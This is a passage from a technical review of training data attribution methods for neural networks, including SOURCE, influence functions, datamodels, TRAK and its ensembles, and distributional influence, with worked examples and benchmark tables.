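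An influence function with damping of 1/(ηK) = 0.1 would multiply the gradient by 9.1 in the flat direction, which is nearly the same. Damping, which practitioners usually tune by hand, can therefore approximate the effect of training for a limited time. With a single segment, SOURCE is close to a damped influence function that uses average gradients and curvature instead of final ones.

For C in the two-step line fit, the average gradient is −8 and ηKH is 1, so SOURCE predicts that removing it changes θ by −0.84. The exact derivative gives −0.92, and the influence function at the final weights gives −0.67. The actual change is −1.19.

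Unlike the methods that use a full log, SOURCE estimates an effect that is partly run-specific and partly a mean, because its derivation fixes the initial weights but averages over the random choice of batches. It therefore doesn't need a record of when the run used each example, but it can't distinguish an example used early in a segment from one used late.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE against average results from 5 to 100 retrainings per subset, which suits this target. When every method used a single training run, SOURCE had the highest LDS on all their tasks, including regression, image classification and language modelling. Its advantage was clearest in two situations that the influence function handles badly, when training stopped after three passes through partly corrupted data and when training had two stages on different data. The two-stage test measured how first-stage examples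 affected the final model. SOURCE can multiply a first-stage change by the share that survives the second stage, whereas the influence function cannot separate the stages.

Every method did much worse at predicting the removal of a single example, where the effect is small compared with the noise.

In Quirke and colleagues' test on fine-tuned GPT-2, MAGIC scored 0.983, SOURCE 0.387, and an influence function 0.257. The influence function used EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature one layer at a time so that it is easy to invert. MAGIC's score suggests that the test had almost no noise from seeds, which put SOURCE at some disadvantage because it averages over batch orders. The gap is still large enough to make SOURCE a poor substitute for MAGIC when the exact order of the examples matters.

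SOURCE takes as much computation as one influence-function calculation per checkpoint, so six checkpoints take six times as much. Another version averages the weights within each segment, which reduces this to three times as much with three segments. Both versions use EK-FAC, which never gives negative curvature, so the share of an early change that survives later training can't exceed 1 in any direction. The numbers therefore can't overflow as MAGIC's did over 30,518 steps, but SOURCE also can't represent an early change that does grow during training. The assumption of constant gradients and curvature is also least plausible when the model is changing fastest.

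### With only the final weights

People who download a model often have neither its checkpoints nor the training program. For this situation, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue for measuring how sensitive the final model is to a training example, rather than how much the example contributed during training. They assume that the user has the training data and the final weights.

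The two-weight model from the first section shows why an example's past contribution can't be calculated from the final weights alone. A run that started at (3, 1) ended at (2, 0), and removing the one relevant training example raised the prediction by 1. A run that starts at (2, 0) already fits the example, so its weights don't change and removing the example has no effect. Both runs end with the same weights, so no calculation on those weights can distinguish them.

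Wei and colleagues propose further training as the standard of truth. Starting from the final weights, they continue training on all the data and, separately, on all the data except example i:

sensitivity to i = E[m after further training without i] − E[m after further training with i]

The average is over seeds, which control the order of the data. The second term is needed because most models haven't converged, so further training would change them even with nothing removed. The two-weight model already fits the example, so neither kind of further training changes it. Both terms therefore equal the current prediction, and the sensitivity is 0 regardless of how the example affected the original run.

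Further training takes a lot of computation because it must be repeated for each example and seed, but Wei and colleagues show that several familiar formulas approximate its result. If the further training is short enough that curvature can be ignored, the result is proportional to the dot product of the example's gradient and the query's gradient. Including curvature gives the damped influence function.

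The tests of these approximations covered four tabular datasets, an image classifier and a text classifier, with 100 seeds for each example left out. The gradient dot product often agreed well with further training at first, but the agreement declined as that training continued. Agreement stayed steady for longer with several influence-function methods, though it was never as close as the dot product's best. Agreement was much lower for the image and text models than for the tabular ones. Averaging over more seeds improved agreement, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20.

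The standard has its own weakness in that nobody knows how much further training to use. The examples may rank differently after 10 more steps than after 1,000, and each ranking would be correct for that amount of training. Further training is most useful as a standard for someone who plans to keep training the model.

### What the influence function measures in a network

Two years before SOURCE, Bae and colleagues had asked why influence functions predict retraining so badly in networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, they start from retraining without example i and change the procedure in five steps until it becomes the formula that people compute:

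1. **Warm start.** Retraining begins from the finished weights instead of the initial ones. In a network with many lowest points, it may then end somewhere else.
2. **Proximity.** A penalty, λ/2 times the squared distance from the finished weights, discourages large moves. This is what damping does.
3. **Non-convergence.** A penalty for changing the model's predictions on the training data replaces the training loss, so that an unfinished model has no reason to keep learning.
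4. **Linearisation.** A straight line replaces the true response to removing the example.
5. **Solver.** An approximate calculation replaces the exact inverse of the curvature matrix.

Bae and colleagues treat the first three as changes to the question and only the last two as errors. The procedure after step 3 finds the weights θ that minimise

(1/n) · Σⱼ Dⱼ(θ, θˢ) − (1/n) · ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

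where θˢ is the finished weights. Dⱼ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the prediction on example j has moved. It is the loss at the new prediction, minus the loss at the old one, minus the change that the old slope would imply. For half the squared error, it is half the squared change in the prediction. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function. It is the model that results from pushing up the loss on example i while holding the other predictions and the weights nearly still.

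The three-point line shows what step 3 does. Suppose training stops at θ = 1.5, then continues to convergence without A. The slope rises by 0.9, to 2.4. It would have risen by 0.5 even with A, because training hadn't finished, so only 0.4 is due to the removal. With no damping, the proximal objective gives a rise of 0.3, and its linear approximation, the influence function, gives 0.25.

For each of several networks, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured how much each of the five steps changed the predictions. The first three steps accounted for most of the gap between retraining and the influence function. In a small language model, non-convergence accounted for the largest part. The next table gives the rank correlation between influence-function estimates and three versions of the ground truth, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

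| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the finished weights | Proximal objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 examples, a correlation has to be above about 0.45 to stand out from chance, so the differences within the first column are not meaningful. But the clear contrast with the last column shows that the influence function was accurately computing something other than the result of retraining.

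*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this reading for large language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a remedy for the formula's unrealistic assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) goes further and describes the damped formula as the exact influence for the proximal objective. This is right for a tiny change in an example's data weight, if the formula uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that leaves out the network's own curvature. Estimating the effect of removing the whole example still requires a straight-line extrapolation from that tiny change, which is why the line fit gives 0.25 instead of 0.3.

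A good match with the proximal objective is weaker support for influence functions than it seems, because, as Wei and colleagues point out, the objective is unusual and designed to be close to them. Bae and colleagues found that more damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors, because the weights hardly move, but widens the proximity gap. Increasing the damping can therefore improve the match while making it less informative about retraining.

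Bae and colleagues reply that many uses don't depend on retraining, and that the proximal objective also finds mislabelled examples. That is a fair defence if the goal is to list suspicious examples for inspection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model would have been like without them.

### Sampling models near the finished one

The inverse Hessian causes trouble because networks have many flat directions. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* avoids it by examining many slightly different models around the finished one. It gives each set of weights w a probability proportional to

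exp(−total training loss at w − (γ/2) · ‖w − θ‖²)

so models that fit the training data and lie close to the final weights θ are the most likely. The estimate is then a covariance over this cloud of models:

estimated effect of removing i = Cov(ℓᵢ(w), m(w))

Reducing example i's data weight makes models with a high loss on i more likely. If those models also tend to have a high loss on the query, the average query loss rises, which means the example had been helping. The covariance gives the rate of this rise exactly for a tiny change in the weight, but using it to estimate the effect of full removal is again an extrapolation.

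For the three-point line at its minimum, θ = 2, with γ = 0, the cloud is a bell curve with variance 1/6. The covariance between C's loss and the loss on the test point (1, 3) is 0.39. The influence-function estimate makes up 0.33 of this, and the other 0.06 comes from the curvature of the two losses. The true effect of removing C is 1.5, so the extra term brings the estimate only slightly closer.

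For a real network, the program draws models from the cloud around the final weights by taking training steps with added noise and a constant pull back towards those weights. At each draw, it records the loss on every training example and query of interest. The method works for any differentiable network and does not require approximating the Hessian. It can also score individual tokens with little extra computation, because one pass over a text produces the loss on each of its tokens.

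On an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian scores predicted the effects of retraining about as well as EK-FAC, but EK-FAC was around five times faster. For the largest language models tested, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at scoring 400 training sequences against 18 queries. Accuracy was not tested on those models because retraining them would have taken too much computation. On a language model small enough to retrain, with 14 million weights, the Bayesian scores did worse than EK-FAC, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of sampling.

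More draws reduce the random error, but they don't help if the sampler explores the wrong region. Choosing γ is a separate problem, because γ sets the size of the cloud and so helps define the effect being estimated. The temperature, which controls how strongly the training loss confines the cloud, also helps define that effect. The paper reports that its image results were stable over a wide range of settings, but it gives no rigorous way to choose those settings. It also describes its method as a form of distributional attribution, since the estimate is a shift in an average over models. But those models all surround a single trained model, and a new training run could end far outside the cloud.

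## Estimating the average effect over retrainings

In the pilot calculation above, measuring the mean effect of one example took 1,600 training runs, 800 with the example and 800 without it. Doing this for each of 50,000 examples would take about 40 million runs, even if they all shared one set of baseline runs. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) instead uses every run to estimate the effect of every example. Each model is trained on a random subset of the data, usually half, so any one example is present in about half the runs and missing from the others. The same set of runs can therefore be used to compare training with and without each example.

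### Fitting a datamodel

A datamodel is a formula that predicts the measurement for one query from a list of the examples in the training subset:

predicted measurement = β₀ + the sum of βᵢ over the examples i in the subset

To find the coefficients β, one trains a model on each subset, records the measurement, and fits a linear regression of the measurements on the presence or absence of each example. The regression does not use the content of the examples. All queries share the same trained models, so a new query needs only a new regression.

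For example, suppose we fit a line to each of four subsets of the points A = (1, 0), B = (1, 2) and C = (2, 5), and measure each line's loss on the test point (1, 3).

| Training subset | θ | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 0.5 |

B and C each appear in one of the two subsets with A and one of the two without A. Their contributions therefore cancel, and A's coefficient is the average with A minus the average without A, (4.5 + 0.5)/2 − (0.5 + 0.125)/2 = +2.19. The same calculation gives −1.81 for B and −2.19 for C, and β₀ is 2.31. A coefficient describes the effect of adding an example, so removing it has the opposite effect.

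We can test the formula on the three pairs, which played no part in the fit.

| Training subset | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | −1.69 | 0.18 |
| A and C | 2.31 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 2.69 | 2.00 |

The predicted losses are in the right order, so the LDS over these subsets is 1. Their values are inaccurate, and one is negative, which is impossible for a squared error.

In a real network, each run also has its own seed, so the regression averages over both seeds and subsets. Ilyas and colleagues prove that with random halves of the data and enough runs, an ordinary regression coefficient approaches a difference in means, apart from a scale factor. The difference is the average result of the runs that included the example minus the average result of the runs that did not. It measures the example's mean effect over many half-sized data sets and seeds, not its effect on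 any particular trained model.

This method gives precise estimates with relatively few runs because every run is used to estimate the effect of every example. Of any 1,600 runs on random halves, about 800 include a given example and 800 do not, which matches the size of the pilot experiment. The results vary more than in the pilot because the rest of the subset changes from run to run. The regression can account for some of that extra variation but not all of it.

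### Four million trained models

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each regression estimates 50,000 coefficients from noisy results. Ilyas and colleagues add a penalty on the total size of the coefficients (the lasso), which sets many of them to exactly zero. A penalised regression on 10,000 trained models predicted new results better than an unpenalised one on 300,000.

The main CIFAR-10 experiments used 300,000 small classifiers, each trained on a random half of the data. Other experiments used 600,000 classifiers trained on subsets of 75%, 750,000 on subsets of 20% and 1.5 million on subsets of 10%. Including models trained on satellite photographs, the total was about four million. Training one CIFAR-10 model took 17 seconds on a single GPU, so a machine with eight GPUs could train the 300,000 in about a week.

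Ilyas and colleagues measured the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. To check the predictions, they trained 100 models on each of several new subsets and averaged their margins. The correlation between predicted and actual averages was above 0.99. This correlation was computed across many test images, some of which have much higher margins than others whatever the subset, so it makes the method look more accurate than an LDS would, because an LDS is computed for one query at a time.

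In a harder test, they removed between 10 and 1,280 images from the full training set, chosen because the datamodel or another method had ranked them as important for a query. They then compared the predicted and actual changes in the average margin. The rank correlation, again pooled over queries, was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on the satellite photographs. They also searched for the smallest removal that would make the average model misclassify a test image. Removing about 250 training images or fewer was enough for about half of 300 test images, and removing 40 or fewer was enough for a fifth of them. The best competing method needed more than 600 removals to reach a fifth.

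### Subset size changes the question

In the line fit, the datamodel ranks B among the most helpful points, although removing B from the full data set changes nothing. Both results are correct. B alone gives a slope of 2, which is much better than the slope of 0 from A alone. But A and C together also give a slope of 2, so adding B to them doesn't change the slope.

Replacing the three single-point subsets with the three pairs gives a datamodel for larger subsets. Fitting it to one training run on each pair and one on all three points gives coefficients equal to the leave-one-out effects with the sign reversed.

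| Point | Coefficient from single points and the full set | Coefficient from pairs and the full set |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2.19 | +0.32 |
| B | −1.81 | 0 |
| C | −2.19 | −1.50 |

The same thing happens with photographs. If a training set contains hundreds of planes against blue skies, a large random subset will always include plenty of them, and no single one will affect the prediction for another such plane. Small subsets sometimes contain few of them, and the regression then divides their joint effect among them. An unusual query that depends on three or four training images needs large subsets, because small ones usually lack those images and the regression can't identify them. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted at any one subset size predicted the effects of some kinds of removal better than others, so they used several sizes.

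A datamodel of any subset size still adds up separate contributions. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which this loses information. The measurement is 1 if the subset contains example 1 or 2 and also contains example 3 or 4, and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, all four examples should get the same score, 0.25, so a sum of scores predicts that removing any two of them lowers the measurement by 0.5. But removing 1 and 2 lowers it by 1, and removing 1 and 3 leaves it unchanged. The paper fits nonlinear datamodels, which can represent such cases, but their advantage disappears if one reduces them to a score per example and adds up the scores.

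### TRAK

Few people can train 300,000 copies of the model they care about. TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced along with the LDS, replaces most of the retraining with a calculation on each trained model. For a classifier, the measurement is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The calculation has five steps:

1. **Linearise the model.** Near its final weights, treat the measurement on each example as a straight-line function of the weights, with slope given by the example's gradient. The network then behaves like logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with these gradients as its inputs.
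2. **Project the gradients.** A gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. Multiply it by a random matrix to shorten it to k numbers, which approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. Park and colleagues used a k of 20,000 for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.
3. **Solve the regression.** Logistic regression has a well-known formula for the effect of leaving out one example, and TRAK uses a simplified version of it.
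4. **Average over models**, each trained on a different random half of the data.
5. **Shrink the scores.** Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set the smallest ones to zero. This helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on tasks with two classes.

The formula in step 3 is

score of example i = φ(z)ᵀ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

where φ(z) and φᵢ are the projected gradients of the query and the training example, Φ stacks those of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to example i's correct class. The inverse matrix does the job of the inverse Hessian in the influence function. A positive score means that the example raises the query's measurement, so removing it should lower the measurement.

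Suppose k is 1, the query's projected gradient is 1, and three training examples have projected gradients 1, 1 and 2 and probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Then ΦᵀΦ is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and the scores are 0.1/6 = 0.017, 0.5/6 = 0.083 and 0.4/6 = 0.067. The first two examples have the same gradient, but the second scores five times as high because the model assigns it a much lower probability.

Park and colleagues tested the formula above on CIFAR-2, the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10. The LDS was 0.499 for the full formula, 0.391 without the factor 1 − pᵢ and 0.056 without the inverse matrix.

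Training on random halves in step 4 brings the target close to a datamodel's. It also makes the effect of duplicated examples measurable. If the training set contains two copies of a photograph, removing one from the full set does almost nothing. But about half of the random subsets that contain a given copy lack the other, and in those subsets the copy can have a larger effect.

### How large are TRAK's errors?

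Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, worked out how much error each step of TRAK adds for models with fewer weights than training examples. Replacing the model with a linear approximation can produce an error as large as the effect being estimated. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no further error. The projection shrinks all the scores, especially the large ones.

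They illustrated this with a three-class classifier that has 200 weights. For each training example, they computed its effect on itself, which should be large, and its effect on an unrelated query, which should be small. They then divided the 5th percentile of the effects expected to be large by the 95th percentile of those expected to be small. A ratio above 1 means the two groups are easy to tell apart.

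| Scores | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True effects | 1.66 |
| After linearisation | 1.49 |
| TRAK with k = 150 | 1.42 |
| TRAK with k = 100 | 1.11 |
| TRAK with k = 50 | 0.89 |
| TRAK with k = 20 | 0.42 |

So TRAK can be fairly good at identifying which examples matter a lot, but poor at estimating the exact order or size of their effects. The numbers don't apply directly to large networks, which usually have more weights than training examples. Park and colleagues got useful scores with a k that was a tiny fraction of the number of weights. In their experiments, increasing k raised the LDS up to a point and then lowered it, and that point was higher when they averaged over more models.

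### What averaging can and cannot remove

Averaging over an ensemble reduces the noise that a TRAK score picks up from the model's seed, its training subset and the random projection. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* describes the result with a formula for an ensemble of E members:

LDS with E members ≈ (LDS with unlimited members) / √(1 + c/E)

Here c is the ratio of noise to signal in one ensemble member's predictions, with both measured as variances over training subsets. The formula strictly applies to the ordinary correlation, but rank correlations were close to it in the paper's tests. One can also use the formula to forecast the gain from a larger ensemble.

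Suppose the limit is 0.5 and c is 4. An ensemble of one member then scores 0.22, five members score 0.37, 20 score 0.46 and 100 score 0.49. Going from 20 members to 100 takes five times as much training and raises the score by 0.03. The gap between 0.5 and 1 comes from errors that all the members share, such as the straight-line approximation, so adding members can't close it.

TRAK's averaging method adds another shared error. Each score is the product of two factors, 1 − pᵢ and the rest of the score, and Park and colleagues average each factor over the models before multiplying. Suppose the factors are 0.9 and 1 in one model and 0.1 and 5 in another. The scores are 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7, but the averaged factors are 0.5 and 3, whose product is 1.5. The difference, 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, is the covariance between the factors, and Tong and colleagues point out that adding more models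 generally doesn't remove it.

Even so, averaging the factors works better in practice. On CIFAR-2 it gave an LDS of 0.499, against 0.416 for averaging whole scores. Park and colleagues chose it mainly for numerical stability. A less noisy estimate can easily rank subsets better, even if it is slightly biased.

### How the LDS grows with the ensemble

On CIFAR-2, TRAK's LDS was 0.096 with one model and 0.203 with five. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.122, 0.217 and 0.275 with one, three and five models for a small network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits. These three figures grow almost exactly as the square root of the number of models, the fastest growth the formula above allows, so the scores from one model must have been mostly noise.

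Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels on four tasks. They tested both methods against the average output of five models retrained on each of 100 random halves of the training set. In one of the tasks, QNLI, a BERT model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

| Task | TRAK: models used | TRAK: LDS | Datamodels: models used | Datamodels: LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5 | 0.203 | 1,000 | 0.162 |
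| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | 10 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 0.145 |

Datamodels overtake TRAK when they can use many more runs, because more runs bring them closer to the best possible sum of scores, while TRAK's shared errors remain. The two methods also agree less about single examples than the table might lead one to expect, since two sets of scores can predict results for random halves about equally well and still differ on a single example. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.26 with 100 TRAK models, among examples with a nonzero datamodel coefficient.

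### Ensembles without all the training

Most of the compute for a TRAK ensemble goes into training its members. Using several checkpoints from each run reduces the number of runs needed. With 100 checkpoints in total, Park and colleagues got an LDS of 0.355 on CIFAR-10 when every checkpoint came from a separate run, 0.350 when they came from ten runs and 0.329 when they came from five. Stopping training early also saved compute but lowered the LDS modestly, from 0.308 with the full 25 passes through the data to 0.293 with 15.

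Deng and colleagues create extra ensemble members from a trained model without training it further. Their dropout ensemble switches off a random tenth of the units in certain layers, computes the scores, and repeats this with other random choices, called masks. On three of their four tasks, five trained models with masks had a higher LDS than 25 without them, which cuts training time by 80%. On the fourth task, which used a network that generates piano music, one model with masks did better than ten without.

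However, scoring takes longer because every mask needs its own gradients. Five models with 25 masks each need 125 rounds of scoring, five times as many as 25 separate models. A variant that applies the masks only to the factor 1 − pᵢ roughly halves the scoring time with similar accuracy, but it uses more memory, up to 4.8 gigabytes instead of 0.3 on the digits.

The LoRA ensemble trains one model on all the data, then fine-tunes several small sets of added weights, each on a different random half of the data. It was tested only on the music network, where one model with three sets of added weights had about the same LDS as five separate models. It took 78% less training time and 61% less scoring time, and had 80% fewer weights to store.

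### Do cheap members replace new seeds?

Masks and added weights all start from a finished model, so they vary around one result of training. Suppose a score has variance b between training runs and a further variance v between masks on the same model. With I training runs and D masks on each, the average has variance

b/I + v/(I · D)

If b is 1 and v is 4, a single model with a single mask has variance 5. Using 25 masks on that model reduces the variance to 1.16, almost as low as the 1.0 from five separate models with one mask each. Reducing it below 1 requires training more models, however many masks are used.

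TRAK draws a new random projection for every mask, so as a check, Deng and colleagues also repeated the projection alone on the digit classifier, with dropout switched off.

| Repeats per model | What varies | LDS, 1 model | LDS, 3 models | LDS, 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.122 | 0.217 | 0.275 |
| 10 | Projection | 0.210 | 0.335 | 0.398 |
| 10 | Projection and dropout | 0.249 | 0.399 | 0.457 |
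| 25 | Projection | 0.217 | 0.351 | 0.413 |
| 25 | Projection and dropout | 0.316 | 0.458 | 0.502 |

Between 50% and 70% of the improvement comes from repeating the projection, which is unrelated to training seeds. Repetition reduces the noise that TRAK's own projection introduces, and a larger k might do the same. The rest of the improvement comes from dropout. New training runs still help a lot. With 25 dropout masks, going from one trained model to five raises the LDS from 0.316 to 0.502.

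Ensemble members that take little compute are therefore a useful supplement to separate runs. They are unsuitable for measuring how much an example's effect varies between seeds, because most of that variation may lie outside the neighbourhood of one model. LoRA members span a slightly wider range of models, since each is trained on its own half of the data, but the model they share has already been trained on all of it.

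### Comparing the estimators

The November 2026 paper on causal validation tests four current methods against 28,000 retrained models. The methods are TRAK, the EK-FAC influence function, SOURCE and TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products over several checkpoints. The retrained models cover 300 random halves of CIFAR-10 with 40 seeds each, and 400 random halves with 20 seeds each for both QNLI and a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Single-model TRAK gave the noisiest scores. Estimating the noise reliably on CIFAR-10 required five TRAK members, while two were enough for the other methods.

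An EK-FAC ensemble of ten models reached an LDS of 0.464 on GPT-2. Quirke and colleagues reported 0.257 for EK-FAC on a fine-tuned GPT-2, but the two tests had different targets.

| Test | Data left out | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | A random half | Average over 5 seeds | TRAK with 20 models, CIFAR-10: 0.27 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | A random 1% | One run with everything else fixed | MAGIC, CIFAR-10: 0.96; best other method: 0.25 |
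| *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* | A random half | Average over 5 seeds | EK-FAC with 10 models, GPT-2: 0.46 |

We therefore can't conclude from MAGIC's 0.96 and TRAK's 0.27 that MAGIC would estimate mean effects better. Averaging MAGIC's scores over seeds could estimate the mean effect, but it would take a lot of compute. If a good average takes about 50 runs, as Lee and colleagues' results suggest, the backward passes alone use at least as much compute as 150 training runs for a single query, while a TRAK ensemble of 100 models can score any number of queries.

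"Average over seeds" also varies in meaning. The CIFAR-10 models start from new random weights each time, but the GPT-2 models all start from the same pre-trained checkpoint, so their average covers only variation in data order and dropout. A high LDS for the GPT-2 models is therefore little evidence of what would happen if someone repeated the pre-training.

People usually want to remove particular examples, although random halves are convenient for testing. Park and colleagues tried removing particular examples with a language model fine-tuned on short texts containing facts. For each of 50 questions that the model had learned to answer, they removed the texts that TRAK ranked highest, retrained, and averaged the results over eight models. Accuracy fell by 34%. It fell by only 12% when they removed the texts that annotators marked as stating the fact, and by 10% when they removed the closest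 matches from a keyword search. The model had evidently learned many of the facts from texts that do not state them directly, for example by combining two other facts or copying a sentence pattern.

Many users start by asking for the mean effect of removing one example from the full data set, and this is where the evidence is thinnest. Every method performed poorly on this question in Bae and colleagues' tests. Datamodels and TRAK both average over random halves of the data, where an example competes with fewer others, so even a perfect estimate of their target can give the wrong answer for a point like B.

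## Estimating changes in the whole distribution of models

TRAK and datamodels predict how removing data changes the average of a measurement over seeds. They don't show whether the removal would also make training less predictable or cause a few runs to fail badly. Finding that out requires estimating the distribution of the measurement with and without the data, then comparing the two.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues call this difference the distributional influence of the data. Its mean, variance and Wasserstein versions use the three comparisons introduced earlier.

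The Wasserstein distance is the least root-mean-square distance by which one distribution must move to become the other, so it responds to changes in both the mean and the spread. For two normal distributions, its square is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose a model's prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5 over seeds. Removing one example shifts the mean by 0.3 and leaves the spread unchanged, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.3. Removing another shifts the mean by only 0.1 but doubles the standard deviation, so the distance is √(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.51. The second example therefore has the larger effect by Wasserstein distance, even though it shifts the mean less.

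In the small regression problem mentioned earlier, the mean and Wasserstein rankings also have different training points at the top. But the Wasserstein distance has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish a removal that makes training more consistent from one that makes it less consistent.

### Shifting a set of trained models

The direct way to estimate any of these is to train many models with the data and many without. Mlodozeniec and colleagues avoid the second set of training runs:

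1. Train several models on all the data, each with a different seed.
2. For each model, use unrolled differentiation to estimate how removing the data would change its weights, and so its measurement.
3. Add each estimated change to that model's measurement, and compare the shifted set with the original one.

Here is an invented example with four models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
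|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with the data | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Estimated change | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Estimated loss without the data | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.30 |

The average stays at 1.0, but the variance rises from 0.025 to 0.056, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.08. In general,

new variance = old variance + 2 · Cov(loss, change) + Var(change)

so the estimated spread can change only if the estimated changes differ between models. A method that gives every model the same change can detect a shift in the mean and nothing else.

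Using the same models for both sets removes a lot of noise. If the data have no effect, every estimated change is 0 and so is the Wasserstein distance. If each set instead contained 50 freshly trained models, the two averages would typically differ by a fifth of a standard deviation even with no effect, and the Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than that difference.

Errors in the estimated changes matter more for the whole distribution than for its mean. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, unrelated to the models' losses, add 0.01 to the estimated variance after the data is removed, and using more models doesn't reduce this. Consistently overestimating the changes can also distort the variance. Suppose four models have losses of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, and removing the data would change them by +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, making them all equal. A method that doubled every change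 would estimate losses of 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8, which have the same variance as the original losses, although the true variance would fall to zero.

EK-FAC's estimates are often too large or too small by a big factor. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct the scale without retraining. They take the gradients of the training examples, multiply each by the true Hessian and then by EK-FAC's approximate inverse, and find the single scaling factor that brings the results closest to the original gradients. Each product with the true Hessian takes about as long as one ordinary gradient calculation. The correction only slightly improved the ranking of removals, but without it the predicted distributions did not look reasonable.

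### Tests on concrete and handwritten digits

To test the procedure, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 50 small networks to predict the strength of concrete and removed a random 10% of the data. The outputs of retrained networks were closer to the shifted outputs than to the original ones, measured by both the difference in averages and the Wasserstein distance. So the procedure does better than the weak baseline of assuming that nothing changes.

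They also ranked 20 random subsets, each missing 10% of the data, by how much the removal changed the measurement, using 50 retrained models per subset. The next table compares the rankings. The footrule distance adds up how many places each subset moves between two rankings, so it is 0 for identical rankings and 200 for opposite ones. The last row gives the average distance between unrelated rankings.

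| Data | Rankings compared | Footrule distance | Overlap in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Mean and Wasserstein | 27.4 | 47% |
| MNIST | Mean and Wasserstein | 32.2 | 54% |
| Concrete | Mean and variance | 129.7 | 8% |
| MNIST | Mean and variance | 106.3 | 11% |
| – | Two random rankings | 133 | 10% |

For random removals, then, the Wasserstein ranking mostly reflects the size of the mean effect and has little or no relation to the variance ranking. Some of this mismatch must be noise, because a variance estimated from 50 runs is typically off by about 20%, and removing a random tenth of the data may not change the true variance by more than that.

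When Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried to predict these rankings, only unrolled differentiation captured the changes in variance, and none of the influence-function methods did. But they used influence functions to find the handwritten digits mentioned earlier, and retraining confirmed the prediction that removing those digits would lower the variance. The two results are compatible, since finding a few extreme examples is easier than ranking random subsets that all have similar effects. For now, an influence-function estimate of a change in variance is best treated as a suggestion of which examples to leave out in a retraining test.

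### Pruning data for a vision transformer

The conference version of the paper adds a larger test, in which Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained ten Swin vision transformers with different seeds, each for 256 passes through CIFAR-10. For each model, they used EK-FAC influence functions to estimate how removing each training image would change the validation loss. They then removed 5,000 of the 50,000 images in two ways. In the fixed-seed version, each model had its own list of images to remove, and they retrained it with its original seed. In the distributional version, they averaged the estimates over all ten models and removed the same 5,000 images from each model's training data.

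Both versions raised the average accuracy on test images, and the shared list raised it more. If influence functions predicted run-specific effects perfectly, they argue, a separate list for each model should do at least as well as a shared one. They conclude that influence functions work better as a distributional method. Their explanation is that training is chaotic, so a retrained network can end up far from the original even with the same seed, and a small shift of the original weights then gives little information about it.

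That explanation fits the instability measured in the pilot experiments, but the result doesn't establish it. Averaging ten sets of scores reduces noise in the estimates, which would help even if run-specific effects were perfectly predictable. Removing images may also have changed the order of the remaining images despite the reused seed, a problem that Mlodozeniec and colleagues mention.

The shared list also used only mean influence, so the experiment is good evidence for averaging scores over seeds before pruning, which a TRAK ensemble also does, but it provides no evidence about the variance or Wasserstein versions. Those versions have had one larger trial, on an image generator trained on artworks with five seeds. The Wasserstein, mean and single-seed rankings picked out different training images, but one can't tell which ranking was most useful without retraining.

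### From unrolled differentiation to the influence function

Unrolled differentiation takes too much computation for large models, so in practice the procedure uses influence functions instead, as in the pruning test. Their usual derivation assumes a unique minimum, which deep networks don't have. Mlodozeniec and colleagues nevertheless call influence functions "secretly distributional" and support this with two theorems.

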